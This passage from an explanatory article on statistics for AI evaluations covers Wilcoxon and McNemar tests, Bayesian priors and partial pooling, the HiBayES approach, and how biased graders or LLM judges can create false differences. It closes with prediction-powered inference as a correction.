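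For the worked example, the exact Wilcoxon p-value is 24/128, or 0.19. The test uses the fact that task 4 had the largest gain, but not how much larger it was. It also doesn't test the average gain. An intervention that helps a few tasks a lot and harms many slightly could raise the average pass rate while the Wilcoxon test favored the baseline.

None of this directly validates an analysis of repeated runs. evalstats offers intervals for such runs, including versions of the Wilson and Bonett–Price intervals, but Arawjo left validating them for later work.

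### What Bayesian models add

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the effect before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. Evaluators can then calculate the probability that the tool helps, which is what many of them want to know.

In run 1 of the worked example, four discordant tasks favored the tool and one favored the baseline. With a flat prior, which treats every possible share of discordant tasks favoring the tool as equally likely, the probability that the tool is better is 57/64, or 89%. The remaining 11% is exactly half of the two-sided mid-p value of 0.22, and the same relation holds for any *b* and *c*. A flat prior therefore gives McNemar's test a more natural interpretation but adds no evidence.

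A different prior changes the answer. Suppose the evaluator had already seen 20 discordant tasks with similar tools, split 10 to 10, and gave each the same weight as one of the five new tasks. The probability that this tool helps would fall from 89% to 72%. With 500 new discordant tasks instead of five, the same prior would hardly matter.

Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors for the two accuracies and a prior for the correlation that favors positive values. Their method draws 10,000 combinations from these priors, weights each by how well it fits the results, and computes the interval from the weighted draws. It did well in their simulations of small samples, but they generated the main test data from the same priors, which nearly guarantees good average coverage. When they tried data that didn't match the priors, coverage was generally no worse than with simple intervals.

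The method produces more false positives with larger samples. In Arawjo's tests, its false positive rate rose from 2% with 20 items to 9% with 100, probably because few of the 10,000 draws fit the results well when there are many results.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, argue more broadly for Bayesian mixed models. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, where a single task in an agent evaluation can cost hundreds of dollars, and they focus on evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Their models use *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, by more when the group has less data.

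In the worked example, about 71% of the variation between the 12 observed differences seems to reflect real differences in the tool's effect, and the rest is noise between runs. A simple linear version of partial pooling therefore keeps 71% of each task's distance from the average gain of 20 points. This shrinks task 4's gain from 100 points to 77 and task 7's loss from 20 points to 9, while the average gain stays at 20. The adjusted values are better guesses than the observed differences at the results of another five runs of those tasks.

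Priors can also help when ordinary software can't fit a mixed model, because they rule out infinite effects. *Quality Without Usefulness* refits its non-significant results with a prior that puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between about 1/19 and 19. Priors this weak make little difference with moderate amounts of data. Kuhn and Couch fitted their model both ways and got almost the same odds ratios and intervals.

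Stronger priors need justification. In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, the prior for the spread between subject areas has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which they call mildly informative. The language model scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers per area easily outweighed the prior, but a dozen tasks might not have. An evaluator with few tasks should report the result under at least two reasonable priors and check that the simulation behind the posterior converged. Luettgau and colleagues check convergence by running four separate chains of random draws and confirming that they agree.

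One of their rules seems unsafe. They conclude that two language models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. With very little data, both intervals are wide, so this can happen for lack of evidence. It is better to compute the posterior for the difference itself and check whether it lies within a margin chosen in advance.

### When the scoring is wrong

Every method so far assumes the grader's passes and fails are correct. Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones, equally in both conditions. The measured difference is 85% of the true one, so a true gain of 20 points is measured as 17. These errors make real effects harder to detect, but they don't create a difference where there is none.

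Grading errors that differ between conditions can create a false difference. If the tool makes wrong answers look more convincing, the grader might pass 15% of them instead of 10%. A tool that left the true pass rate at 41.7% would then seem to raise it by about 3 points. Adding tasks or runs would not remove this false gain but would make it more statistically significant.

The risk is greatest when another language model does the grading. Arawjo simulated a comparison of two system prompts on 60 practice interviews, with a judge that rewarded length. The new prompt improved the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge scored it 0.08 points lower than the old one. The judge's scores agreed closely with human scores overall, so high agreement doesn't rule out this kind of error. On scales from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when standard measures of agreement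 were between 0.80 and 0.90. For pass/fail scores, better agreement lowered the risk, but with a strongly biased judge the false positive rate could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81.

His remedy is *prediction-powered inference*. People score a random sample of the items under both conditions, and the gap between their scores and the judge's gives an estimate of the judge's bias. The analysis subtracts this bias and widens the interval to reflect the estimate's uncertainty. In the interview example, the corrected gain was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, based on 15 human-scored items per condition, though Arawjo recommends at least 30.

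evalstats can't yet combine this correction with repeated runs. An evaluator with five runs per task can still have people grade a random sample of runs from both conditions, without telling them which condition each run came from, and compare the grader's error rates. Automatic tests for code need the same check, because a faulty test that rejects a correct solution will reject it in all five runs.
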